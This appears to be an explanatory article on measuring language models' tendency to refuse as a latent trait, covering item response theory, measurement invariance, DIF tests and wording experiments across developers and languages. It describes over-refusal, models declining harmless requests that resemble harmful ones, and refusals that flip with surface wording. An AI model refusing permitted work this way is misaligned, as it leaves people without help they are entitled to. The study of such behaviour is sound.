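# Measuring a language model's tendency to refuse as a latent trait, and testing whether the measurement holds across wordings, languages and developers

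## What it means to measure refusal as a trait

A large language model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked, in whole or in substance. Models differ in how often they refuse, and researchers have begun to study those differences with tools that psychologists built to measure ability and personality. These tools treat refusal as a sign of a latent trait, a property that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from a pattern of responses. If models have such a trait, and a test measures it the same way for every model and every phrasing, then a statement like "model A is more inclined to refuse than model B" has a definite meaning. Otherwise, the statement may hold only for the prompts tested.

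Suppose one person asks a model how to pick the lock on a filing cabinet, and the model refuses. Another asks the same model for the steps to open a filing cabinet's lock without its key, and the model lists them. Both people want the same instructions, neither has said whose cabinet it is, and the instructions would do as much or as little harm in either conversation. The model may have a stable tendency to refuse, which the two wordings trigger to different degrees. Or it may have no such tendency and have refused only because of the word "pick". Telling these explanations apart takes many replies, and even then it is not always possible. People also answer survey questions differently when the wording changes, and psychologists have statistical methods for separating the effect of the person from the effect of the question.

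### How replies become scores

Models refuse because their developers train them to. After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some replies over others. The part of this further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests is called safety training. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes the tendency to decline such requests as a behavioural disposition that an identifiable training process induces. This is a reason to expect a measurable tendency, but a weaker reason to expect a single trait. Instead of a general reluctance, training could just as easily produce a loose set of habits, such as one for requests about weapons and another for requests for medical advice.

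Training can also cause over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one. The refusal in the filing-cabinet case counts as over-refusal only if the request is harmless, and in practice the people who write the test prompts decide this in advance.

Those prompts come in benchmarks, fixed sets of test items that researchers put to many models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, assembled eight of them and collected replies from up to 192 models. One of the eight, TruthfulQA, tests whether answers are true. The other seven bear on refusal:

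| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | refusal of harmful requests | text matching | 520 |
| HarmBench | refusal of harmful requests | language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | refusal of harmful requests | language model trained for the task | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusal of harmful requests | classifier | 802 |
| AHB | refusal of harmful requests | language model | 676 |
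| OR-Bench-Hard | over-refusal | language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | harm that depends on context | text matching | 200 |

The counts leave out items on which every model did the same, because those items can't show how models differ. The 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed give a fair idea of what the harmful requests contain. They cover cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, copyright, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activity, with a small remainder. Half are direct requests, a quarter place the request inside a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for the text of copyrighted works. Over-refusal benchmarks instead contain requests that only look harmful.

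The choice of judge, shown in the third column, can change the results. A judge is the person, program or language model that labels each reply as a refusal or not. Text matching looks for fixed phrases, typically apologies and statements of inability. It takes little computation, but it will misjudge replies in which the model apologises and then complies, or answers an easier question without saying so. Language-model judges assess the whole reply but have their own biases. For HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues used scores from two such judges, which had rated the safety of each reply on a five-point scale, and counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top mark. A laxer cutoff would have turned some of the failures into passes with the same replies. Safety is also not quite the same as refusal, since a reply can be safe because the model tried to help but produced nothing useful.

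Once a judge has labelled every reply, the labels form a table called the response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the measurement of AI systems, treats this matrix as the basic object of all AI evaluation. Here, each entry is a one or a zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give a one to whichever response the benchmark rewards, so a one on HarmBench is generally a refusal, while a one on OR-Bench-Hard is an answer. That coding suits a study of safety scores, but for measuring refusal as a trait it is simpler to let a one mean "refused" on every item, harmful or harmless. The formulas below follow that convention.

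### From a refusal rate to a trait level

A row can be summarized by its average, the share of items that the model refused, but this share depends on the items as much as on the model. The same model may refuse nearly all of a hundred blunt requests for bomb-making instructions and only a handful of a hundred borderline medical questions. Comparing two models' refusal rates is therefore safe only if both faced the same items, but evaluators often test newer and older models on different sets.

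Even when every model gets the same items, a plain count weighs each refusal equally. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that this loses no information only when all items separate models equally sharply, a special case known as the Rasch model. If some items separate models more sharply than others, it also matters which items a model refused, and the total discards that information. In the eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the sharpness of items within a single benchmark varied by roughly a factor of ten, and statistical tests rejected equal sharpness every time.

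Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that deals with both problems. It predicts each response from the level of the trait in the test-taker and the properties of the item. The version that most work on refusal uses is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The symbols mean the following.

- P(refuse) is the probability that a given model refuses a given item. One can think of it as the share of refusals if the model received the same prompt many times, with some randomness in its replies.
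- θ (theta) is the model's level on the latent trait, here its tendency to refuse. Each model has one value, which is the same for all items.
- b is the item's difficulty: the trait level at which a model has an even chance of refusing it. The word comes from school examinations and can mislead. An item with a high b is one that only the strictest models refuse, so harmless questions should have high values and flagrantly harmful ones low values.
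- a is the item's discrimination: how sharply the item separates models just below b from models just above it.
- exp is the exponential function, which together with the rest of the formula keeps the result between zero and one.

Suppose a model has θ = 1, and the first wording of the filing-cabinet request has a = 1.5 and b = 0. Then a(θ − b) is 1.5, and the probability of refusal is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.82. If the second wording raises the difficulty to b = 1 and leaves a unchanged, the exponent becomes zero and the probability falls to 0.50. On this account, the rewording changed the item while the model's trait level stayed the same, so it is unremarkable for a model with a perfectly stable trait to refuse one wording and answer the other.

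The same rewording affects other models quite differently. It lowers the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.95 for a strict model with θ = 3, which an observer would probably call consistent, and from 0.18 to 0.05 for a permissive model with θ = −1. Only the model near the item's difficulty looks erratic. Counting how often a model's answer flips between wordings therefore has the same defect as a raw refusal rate, because it mixes up the model's tendency to refuse with the difficulty of the items.

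Fitting software estimates θ, a and b together from the table, looking for the values that make the observed ones and zeros most probable. The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for instance, assume that trait levels follow a standard bell curve, so θ = 1 is roughly one standard deviation above the average of the models in the study. It makes no sense to say that a model with θ = 2 refuses "twice as much" as a model with θ = 1. But because the item parameters account for differences between items, models that answered different subsets of items can still be compared on one scale.

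That benefit depends on local independence, the assumption that among models with the same θ, a refusal on one item doesn't help predict a refusal on another. Stanford AIMS Lab mentions shared passages and shared prompt templates as common causes of violations. Two wordings of the same request are likely to violate it too, since a model's quirk about locks will affect its response to both.

### Measurement invariance

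In the example, the first wording had b = 0 for every model, but in practice b may differ between models. One developer might have trained its models on hundreds of conversations about locks, so that they refuse this item more readily than their general strictness would suggest. The item would then measure something different in those models than in the rest.

Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. Wells, in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, introduces it with an imaginary instrument that estimates the perimeter of any object. If the instrument gives the same reading for a circle and a rectangle of equal perimeter, it is invariant. If it reads too high for rectangles, then nobody can recover the true perimeter from the reading alone; one needs to know the shape too. For a response Y, a trait level θ and a group or condition G, the requirement is

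P(Y = 1 | θ, G) = P(Y = 1 | θ)

The response is independent of the group, given the trait. Once a model's θ is known, learning who built the model or what language the prompt was in does not improve the prediction of its response to the item. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning (DIF).

One developer's models may well be stricter on average, and they will then refuse more on every item without violating invariance. Wells calls such a real difference in the trait "impact". Impact is hard to distinguish from a failure of invariance in data, as the numbers from the worked example show. Suppose developer A's models refuse an item 82% of the time and developer B's 50%. A's models could be stricter, with A's at θ = 1, B's at θ = 0, and b = 0 for both. Or all the models could be equally strict, at θ = 1, while the item works differently for the two groups, with b = 0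 for A's and b = 1 for B's. The formula contains only the difference θ − b, so both explanations predict exactly the same percentages. No amount of data on that one item can distinguish them. Doing so requires other items, and an assumption that at least some of them work alike for both groups.

Invariance therefore allows scores to be compared. Researchers usually break the condition into levels, because a test can satisfy part of it. The levels take their names from factor analysis, an older relative of IRT. In *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, Cole and Lacey explain that the two traditions developed separate vocabularies for what is effectively one idea. In a factor model, the expected response is an intercept plus the trait multiplied by a loading. The two-parameter model has the same form when written for the log-odds of refusal, which equal aθ − ab. The discrimination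 a corresponds to the loading, and −ab to the intercept.

Configural invariance, the weakest level, requires every group to have the same number of traits, with the same items reflecting each one. If harmful and harmless requests measured one trait in some models and two in others, there would be no common quantity to compare, and the analysis would have to stop there.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that a one-unit step in the trait has the same effect on an item in each group. Suppose that the filing-cabinet item has a = 1.5 in one group and a = 0.5 in the other, with b = 0 in both. Among models at θ = 1, the first group refuses 82% of the time and the second 62%. At θ = −1 the order reverses, with 18% for the first group and 38% for the second. The direction of the item's bias therefore depends on how strict the models are.

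Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, or equal thresholds where responses fall into categories, as they do here. A threshold is the point on the scale where the expected response changes from one category to the next. Scalar invariance fails in the second story about developers A and B, where the item is uniformly easier to refuse for one group. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument*, a study of patients, equates unequal loadings with non-uniform DIF and unequal intercepts with uniform DIF.

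Comparing averages requires the last of these levels. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, insists on it for comparing people with language models, where matching structure and loadings are necessary but not sufficient. For comparisons among models, versions of a model or sets of prompts, Lin says more cautiously that invariance "may need to be established" before anyone reads a difference in scores as a difference in the trait. The logic seems to be the same in both cases, and a leaderboard that ranks models by strictness compares their levels of the trait.

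### Comparing models and comparing conditions

So far G has mostly stood for a developer. It can also stand for a condition under which the same models answer, such as how the prompt is worded, whether it is in English or Swahili, or whether it is sent alone or inside a customer-service application. Cole and Lacey allow for this in the general theory, where any feature of the person or the context can be the variable that disturbs a measurement. The notation is the same for both uses, but what a researcher can do about the disturbance differs.

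Researchers cannot assign models to developers. Developers differ in their data, policies and much else at once, so a difference on an item between matched models from two companies does not identify its cause. Researchers can, however, control the wording. They can give every model both versions, so that each model serves as its own comparison, and assign the wordings at random, as survey methodologists do in split-ballot experiments. Translation falls between these two cases. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) points out that cross-cultural psychologists treat a translated questionnaire as a separate instrument whose equivalence must be tested, and there is no evident reason to trust a translated safety benchmark more.

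Suppose that every model refuses more in Swahili, and by the same amount on every item when measured in log-odds. The language may have raised the models' tendency to refuse (θ), or it may have made each item easier to refuse (lowered b). If all items discriminate equally, raising every θ by one gives the same predictions as lowering every b by one, so researchers can't tell from the data which happened. To separate the two, they choose anchor items that they assume work the same way in both languages, and they have to justify that assumption.

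Measuring whether a condition changes a model's answer does not settle whether it should. Few people would want the answer to depend on whether a request says "pick" or "open without its key". But a hospital's assistant and a homework tutor for children might properly give different answers to the same question about drug doses. The equation above counts both differences as failures of invariance and does not show which one is a fault.

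### A cause of responses or a summary of them

Everything so far is consistent with the refusal score θ being only a convenient summary of what a model did. It could be useful for ranking models without being a cause of their refusals, just as a household's total spending summarises its purchases but doesn't cause them.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. Correlation with other tests is not enough, and neither is a persuasive interpretation of the scores. For refusal, this means that models must really differ in some attribute, and that this difference must cause one model to refuse the filing-cabinet request when another does not.

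The causal reading makes stronger predictions than the summary reading. If one trait is the common cause of all the refusals, then holding it constant should remove the correlations between items. This is local independence again, but now the common cause explains it. And if a developer changes the trait through training, refusals should shift on every item that depends on it, including items about subjects absent from the training, and by more (in log-odds) on items with higher discrimination. The summary reading makes no such prediction, because training a model to refuse questions about locks would raise its total even if nothing else about the model changed.

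Good fit alone does not show that the intended trait causes the responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, which adopts the definition of Borsboom and colleagues, stresses that different causal structures can generate the same table of responses. For example, two correlated traits can produce the same correlations between items as one general trait with some specific extras. The chapter also describes a coding benchmark with very stable scores, where the top models had memorised the solutions. A refusal benchmark could have a similar problem if all its harmful items contained alarming words and none of its harmless ones did. Models that reacted only to the words, some more strongly than others, could then produce an orderly table with a single clear trait, but that trait would be sensitivity to vocabulary. The chapter describes this kind of influence as a nuisance cause that acts on many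 items at once, and includes sensitivity to prompt format as an example. A single test cannot separate a hidden nuisance cause from the trait of interest. Deliberately varying the wording reveals this one, which is why experiments on wording are so important in disputes about refusal.

Those disputes come down to five views. The simplest is that refusal is one trait, so a single number per model, together with the difficulties of the items, predicts most of what the model will refuse. A second view is that refusal is several traits, so a model can be strict about one kind of request and lax about another, which a single number can't capture. A third is that refusals follow surface cues, features of wording or format that can change without changing the request or its likely harm. A fourth is that refusal is a policy that should vary with context, so a test that scores all variation as error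 measures the wrong thing. The most sceptical view is that trait models do not fit language models, because psychologists designed them for a different kind of test-taker.

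## How to test whether items and wordings work alike

The five views lead to different predictions about what happens when the developer or the wording changes but the request stays the same. Testing those predictions requires a way to tell an unusual item from an unusual model. Educational testers use differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, which compares groups on a single question after matching them on the trait. Another method, the split-ballot experiment, comes from survey research and gives different wordings of a question to random halves of a sample. Both methods can be used on language models with some changes.

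### Matching models before comparing them

Two developers' models can refuse an item at different rates even when the item has no DIF. Suppose 20% of lenient models, 50% of moderate ones and 80% of strict ones refuse an item, whoever built them. Developer A has 10 lenient, 20 moderate and 30 strict models, while developer B has 30, 20 and 10. A's models will refuse the item 60% of the time and B's 40%, although the item works identically for both. This gap is called impact, because it comes from a difference in how strict the developers' models are. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) starts from the distinction between impact and DIF in describing the methods of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation.

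The Mantel-Haenszel test removes impact by comparing developers only within bands of models that have similar total scores. The total score here is the number of refusals on the whole test. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the method in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to test questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. In the invented data below, each developer has 20 models per band.

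| Strictness band | A refused | A complied | B refused | B complied | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 2.43 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 2.25 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 2.43 |

In the low band, the odds of refusal are 6 to 14 for A's models and 3 to 17 for B's, so the odds ratio is (6 × 17) / (14 × 3) = 102/42 = 2.43. The common odds ratio combines the bands by dividing each band's numerator and denominator by the number of models in that band, then dividing the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators. Every band here has 40 models, so the division by band size cancels out, and the common odds ratio is (102 + 144 + 102) / (42 + 64 + 42) = 348/148 = 2.35. Among equally strict models, A's have more than twice the odds of refusing this item.

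ETS converts the ratio to its "delta" scale by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about −2.0 here. The constant is fixed, and it matches the ratio in this example only by coincidence. The minus sign means that the item is harder for B's models, so they need to be stricter before they refuse it. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the rules ETS uses to sort items into three categories. Category A holds items whose absolute value is below 1.0 or whose value is not significantly different from zero. Category C, the most serious, requires an absolute value that is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0. All other items fall into category B.

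A value of −2.0 is large enough for category C, but the category also depends on statistical significance. If the item worked alike for both developers, we would expect 30 refusals from A's models across the three bands, and there were 35. The test statistic for that difference is 3.3 with the usual correction for small samples and 4.1 without it. The conventional cutoff is 3.84, so the item falls in category A with the correction and category B without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 1.0 to 5.4. Even 120 models are therefore too few to say much about one item, and real comparisons often have fewer. When Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF between developers in HarmBench, they had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

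Stewart and colleagues tested 398 items, and a 5% cutoff would flag about 20 of them by chance. They therefore simulated 5,000 response tables in which the developers did not differ, recorded the largest Mantel-Haenszel statistic in each, and flagged only the 13 items that exceeded the 95th percentile of those maxima.

### When the gap changes with strictness

In the invented data the odds ratio is nearly constant across bands, so the DIF is uniform. The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. An example is the earlier item that separates A's models sharply (a = 1.5) and B's models weakly (a = 0.5). With 100 models from each developer in each band, 18 of A's models and 38 of B's refuse in the low band, 50 and 50 in the middle band, and 82 and 62 in the high band. The refusal rates differ by 20 percentage points in both the low and high bands, but the common odds ratio is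 exactly 1 because the differences run in opposite directions and cancel.

Logistic regression avoids the problem by giving the change its own term:

log-odds of refusal = c₀ + c₁S + c₂G + c₃(S × G)

S is a model's score on the test, and G is 1 for A's models and 0 for B's. If c₃ is zero, c₂ is the gap between equally strict models, and a nonzero c₂ means uniform DIF. If c₃ is not zero, the gap widens, narrows or reverses as strictness rises. The researcher fits the equation with and without the last two terms and checks whether those terms improve the prediction. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, instead keeps the Mantel-Haenszel test and adds a second test for a trend in the odds ratio from band to band. In his simulations, the combination had good power and few false alarms.

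Regression is also preferable for refusal data because models refuse most plainly harmful prompts, which leaves some bands with hardly any compliant replies or hardly any models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which tested 315 harmful prompts in ten languages on 61 configurations of 16 models, with up to four randomness settings per model. The Mantel-Haenszel test gave no result for about 32% of the combinations of prompt and language. Almost all the rest fell into category C, because the effect of language was much bigger than the ETS thresholds were meant for. The team relied on logistic regression and used the Mantel-Haenszel results only as a rough check on its ranking of items.

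### What to match on

All these tests match models on a score, and the score comes from items that may show DIF. Zieky explains that ETS handles this by running the analysis twice. After the first run, analysts drop the items that appear to show DIF from the matching score, then test every item again using the new score.

Models matched on a clean score may still differ in what a particular item measures. Zieky's example is a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Two groups with equal totals are roughly equal in algebra but not necessarily in geometry, so fair geometry questions may show DIF. Something similar probably explains many of the 13 HarmBench flags. When Stewart and colleagues scored direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and copyright requests separately, and matched models within each type, only one flag remained. But they warn against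 concluding that the developers do not differ. A score based on a narrow set of items can reflect a real difference between developers in that area, and matching models on that score then hides the difference.

An item can show DIF without being faulty. Women taking a nursing exam may find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do, and Zieky considers the question fair if all nurses should know the answer.

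When most items shift in the same direction, a test can flag the items that did not change. Suppose a rewording makes 250 of 300 requests easier to refuse, all by the same amount, and leaves 50 unchanged. Models then refuse more in total, so a test that matches on the total attributes the increase to greater strictness. The 50 unchanged requests are refused less often than that strictness would predict, so they look harder to refuse and the test flags them. The statistics are correct, but they can only show that some items moved relative to others. To identify which items did not change, the researcher needs anchor items.

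Choosing anchors from the data works well unless many items have DIF in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues first tried the usual method of repeatedly discarding suspicious items, but no prompt of moderate difficulty remained in all ten languages. They then kept prompts with between 5% and 95% safe responses, compared each prompt's fitted parameters in English with those in every other language, and chose the 40 with the smallest average discrepancy. They tested this rule on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. When half the prompts had DIF and the shifts went equally in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors had DIF. When all the shifts went the same way, 34% of the anchors had DIF if 40% of the prompts did. If half the prompts did, 60% of the anchors had DIF, which is worse than picking anchors at random. This is worrying for studies of wording, where an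 alarming verb could easily push most items in one direction.

Items can also differ widely in how much their difficulty shifts between languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested over 100 models on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They traced the instability to particular items rather than a shift of the whole test. Some mathematics questions kept nearly the same difficulty rank in all 11 languages, while others moved across almost the entire range. These are tests of ability, and refusal may behave differently, but a veiled threat is harder to translate than a mathematics problem because it is less clear what the translator must preserve.

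### The split-ballot experiment

Survey researchers can study wording more directly, because they can decide who gets which version. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes the classic case, from 1941. Donald Rugg had interviewers ask a random half of a sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first half, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them. Because the halves were chosen at random, a difference in opinions between them could hardly explain the 21-point gap.

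Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s, asking about a speech by a communist. Bartels (2003) reports in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* that in three experiments, 44–48% of Americans would "not allow" the speech and about half as many would "forbid" it. Bartels also describes surveys from the 1980s in which 20–25% said that the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63–65% said that it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Such effects don't always last. Frankovic reports a 1989 survey in which 34% would forbid a communist's speech and 35% would not allow it.

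The cause of the gap determines what we can infer from it about people's attitudes. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults and attributes the gap to indifferent respondents, who say no to both questions because they endorse neither a ban nor a permission. *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* used the correlations between answers to test whether the two verbs measure the same attitude. It concluded that they do, but that people with similar attitudes express them differently on the answer scale. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, modelled the answering process and found a higher response threshold for "forbid" answers, with a gap that varied across people and issues. In IRT terms, the verb mostly changes the item's difficulty, not the trait it measures. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow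 asymmetry* accordingly treats the two wordings as equally valid measures, which is reasonable as long as nobody compares answers to one with answers to the other.

### The same experiments on language models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They rewrote questions from American opinion surveys in ways known to sway people, including 40 pairs contrasting "allow" with "forbid", and drew 50 answers per question from each of nine models. They also added typing errors, which don't sway people. No model reproduced the human pattern across all five kinds of rewriting, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to typing errors. Models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback reacted less to the rewritten questions than the models they were built from, but usually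 more to the typing errors. The models were from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, so the particular results are out of date, but it is still a good idea to include a change that ought to make no difference.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Five models classified passages of legal text, first by choosing between two labels and then by answering yes or no. In English, all five chose "no" far more often than they had chosen the corresponding label, with increases between 31% and 203%. The models apparently favoured the word "no" itself rather than disagreement, because four of the five still gave more "no" answers than in the neutral version when Braun reversed the question to "Do you disagree that…", which made "no" mean agreement. The results in German and Polish showed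 no consistent pattern, and Braun used only one phrasing per condition.

In the most informative recent experiment, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. He compared a neutral question with one ending in "right?" in three wordings, and asked about both options each time so that a preference for one would cancel out. Adding the tag lowered agreement by an average of 7 points when the neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?", by only 1 point when the prompt also named the alternative, and by 17 points when the question was "Should I go with Luna?"

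Depending on which of those wordings a researcher used, they would have reported mild resistance to leading questions, none, or a great deal. Parikh attributes most of the discrepancy to the neutral questions, which drew 48%, 31% and 71% agreement. Agreement under the tag rose with these baselines, but by less, so the effect was more negative where the baseline was higher. Differences between models were more consistent across wordings. Individual models' tag effects correlated at 0.79 between the first and second wordings, and at 0.56 between the first and third. One wording might therefore be enough to compare models, but several are needed to say that a cue raises or lowers a response.

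These experiments show that models react to wording in ways that survey research on people would not predict. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) points to a structural reason. In a human survey, the questionnaire and the respondent are separate, but a prompt to a language model can also define the persona that answers. Changing the prompt may therefore change the respondent as well as the question. None of the experiments measured refusal, however, and Parikh notes that a "no" in his yes-or-no format can't be distinguished from a refusal to answer.

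### Giving one model both wordings

Rugg needed two groups because people remember what they have just said. A model has no access to its earlier replies in a fresh conversation with any memory feature switched off, so researchers can send the same model both wordings of every request and compare the replies in pairs.

Suppose a model receives 300 requests, each in two wordings. It refuses 120 (40%) in wording 1 and 165 (55%) in wording 2. The paired results are as follows.

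| | Refused in wording 2 | Answered in wording 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in wording 1 | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| Answered in wording 1 | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 165 | 135 | 300 |

The wording made no difference for 225 of the 300 requests. These pairs don't show which wording draws more refusals, so the McNemar test uses only the other 75. If both wordings drew refusals equally often, these 75 would split about evenly between the two directions, but they split 60 to 15. The statistic is (60 − 15)² / (60 + 15) = 2025/75 = 27, far above the cutoff of 3.84. Treating the replies as coming from two separate sets of 300 requests would give only 13.5. Pairing helps because it removes the large differences between requests, which have nothing to do with the wording.

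McNemar's test can miss changes in individual decisions when they cancel out. Suppose the model refuses 120 requests in each wording, but 45 of those are refused only in wording 1 and another 45 only in wording 2. The refusal rates are equal and the McNemar statistic is zero, yet the model's decision changed on 90 requests, or 30%, compared with 25% in the first example. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studied this problem using 10,000 prompts in clusters of paraphrases, and found that a model's overall rate of false refusals can hide substantial contradiction within clusters. A study should report how many decisions changed in each direction, along with the difference in rates. It should also measure how many change between two runs of the same wording, since models choose their words partly at random.

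A paired test on a single item, across many models, can show that a rewording changed the replies to that item but not whether the change was unusual, so it is not yet a DIF test. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) matched Chinese and English answers by model, repetition and item. It notes that its McNemar-type tests do not adjust for a latent trait, so it does not interpret the results as conventional DIF.

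### One formula for both methods

Zhang and colleagues devised a model that separates a general shift from an unusual one. They used it for languages and for safe responses, but it applies just as well to wordings and refusals. For model m, item i and wording w,

P(refuse) = logistic( aᵢ [ (θₘ + δₘw) − (bᵢ + γw + τᵢw) ] )

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The equation is the two-parameter model with three extra terms, all of which are zero for the wording used as the reference.

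- γ (gamma) is the effect of the wording on every item and every model. A positive value makes all requests harder to refuse, and it leaves the ranking of the models as it was.
- τ (tau) is the additional effect on one item, again for all models. This is DIF.
- δ (delta) is the additional effect on one model, for all items. It changes how models compare, so a model that is stricter than another in one wording may be more lenient in the next.

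In the filing-cabinet example, a model with θ = 1 refused the first wording with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.50, because the difficulty rose from 0 to 1. Suppose that avoiding the alarming verb raises the difficulty of refusing every request by 0.5. This general shift is γ, and it would lower the probability of refusing an ordinary item with the same parameters from 0.82 to 0.68. The remaining 0.5 is τ, the shift specific to locks, which lowers the probability for the filing-cabinet item to 0.50. Now suppose another model with θ = 1 has δ = 0.5 in the second wording because its developer trained it on requests in plain language. It still refuses the ordinary item with probability 0.82, which is 14 points higher than the first model, even though the two models were equally likely to refuse it in the first wording.

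The human results fit the same scheme. A higher threshold for "forbid" is a γ. The variation Chessa and Holleman found between issues corresponds to τ, and the variation they found between respondents corresponds to δ. Parikh's data contain a clear case of δ, although for agreement and not refusal. In the first of his wordings, the tag significantly lowered agreement in 35 models and raised it in eight, and a shift common to all models could not produce both effects.

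Zhang and colleagues found all three kinds of shift between languages. For δ, Claude and GPT models were generally safer in English than their overall level in other languages would suggest, and Grok and DeepSeek models were less safe. Some of the largest values of τ turned out to be translation errors. One prompt about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming a car, so models treated it differently. Such errors were rare, however, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

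The replies alone can't determine all of these terms. Adding 0.2 to γ and subtracting 0.2 from every τ for that wording leaves every probability unchanged. So does adding 0.2 to γ and to every δ. Anchors settle the trade-off between γ and τ because their τ is assumed to be close to zero. The researcher can settle the trade-off between γ and δ by requiring δ to average zero across models. Zhang and colleagues also built in an expectation that most values of τ are near zero unless there is strong evidence otherwise in the data. The choice of anchors made a great difference. With one set they rejected, the estimates of γ and τ correlated at 0.94, which made a general effect of language barely distinguishable from effects on single prompts.

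The formula also assumes that each item's discrimination, a, is the same in all wordings, so it can't represent non-uniform DIF. This is a strong assumption. In the same study, logistic regression detected non-uniform DIF in an average of 5.6 of the nine other languages for ordinary prompts, and in three of nine even for the anchors. Dhar and colleagues measured how well the rankings of items agreed across languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the mathematics questions, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Changes of wording within one language presumably have smaller effects, but a careful study would let a vary with wording too and check whether the fit improves.

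### A study of refusal and wording

A study that used all of this might include 300 requests, some harmful and some that only look harmful, with three rewordings of each. Sending all four versions to 60 models ten times each would produce 720,000 replies. That is a large number but not an unusual one, as Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million.

The first step is to check that the rewordings keep the original meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies whether models put a living subject first in their decisions, has a procedure worth copying. One model rewrote each of 285 prompts and was told to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the options, and to add no new hazards or moral rules. Two other models then independently compared each rewrite with the original, and either could reject it. The researchers dropped rejected rewrites without repairing them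 and without regard to how the tested models had answered, which left 262 matched prompts. They read 50 themselves and found no change of meaning. A refusal study would also check whether the likely harm is the same, and people will not always agree on that.

Rewordings are more informative when each changes one identifiable feature, such as the verb or the grammatical form. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly used random paraphrases, which can show that wording matters but not which feature matters. Researchers can also vary two features in all combinations. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals, crossed three phrasings of a task with three answer formats, giving nine prompts, to separate the effect of phrasing from that of format.

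The requests should lie near the boundary between refusing and complying for at least some of the models. A model that refuses a request 99.9% of the time will keep refusing it even after a fairly large shift in log-odds, so the shift won't be visible. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found this problem in a pilot with one small model, whose answers were almost completely fixed for 17 of 18 question pairs. Kang recommends checking for it before interpreting anything else. Parikh applied a similar check, making no claims about the direction of an effect for models that agreed with the neutral question less than 10% of the time.

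Repeating each prompt helps average out random variation in the replies. When Zhang and colleagues simulated models that differed on a single trait, the first statistical dimension captured 24% of the variance with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten. Every repeat should start a new conversation, and the order of wordings and repeats should be random. Companies update their models without notice, so if one wording is tested only in July and another only in October, an update may look like an effect of wording. Whoever judges the replies should not see which wording produced them. A judge that needs context can get the same neutral summary of the request for every wording.

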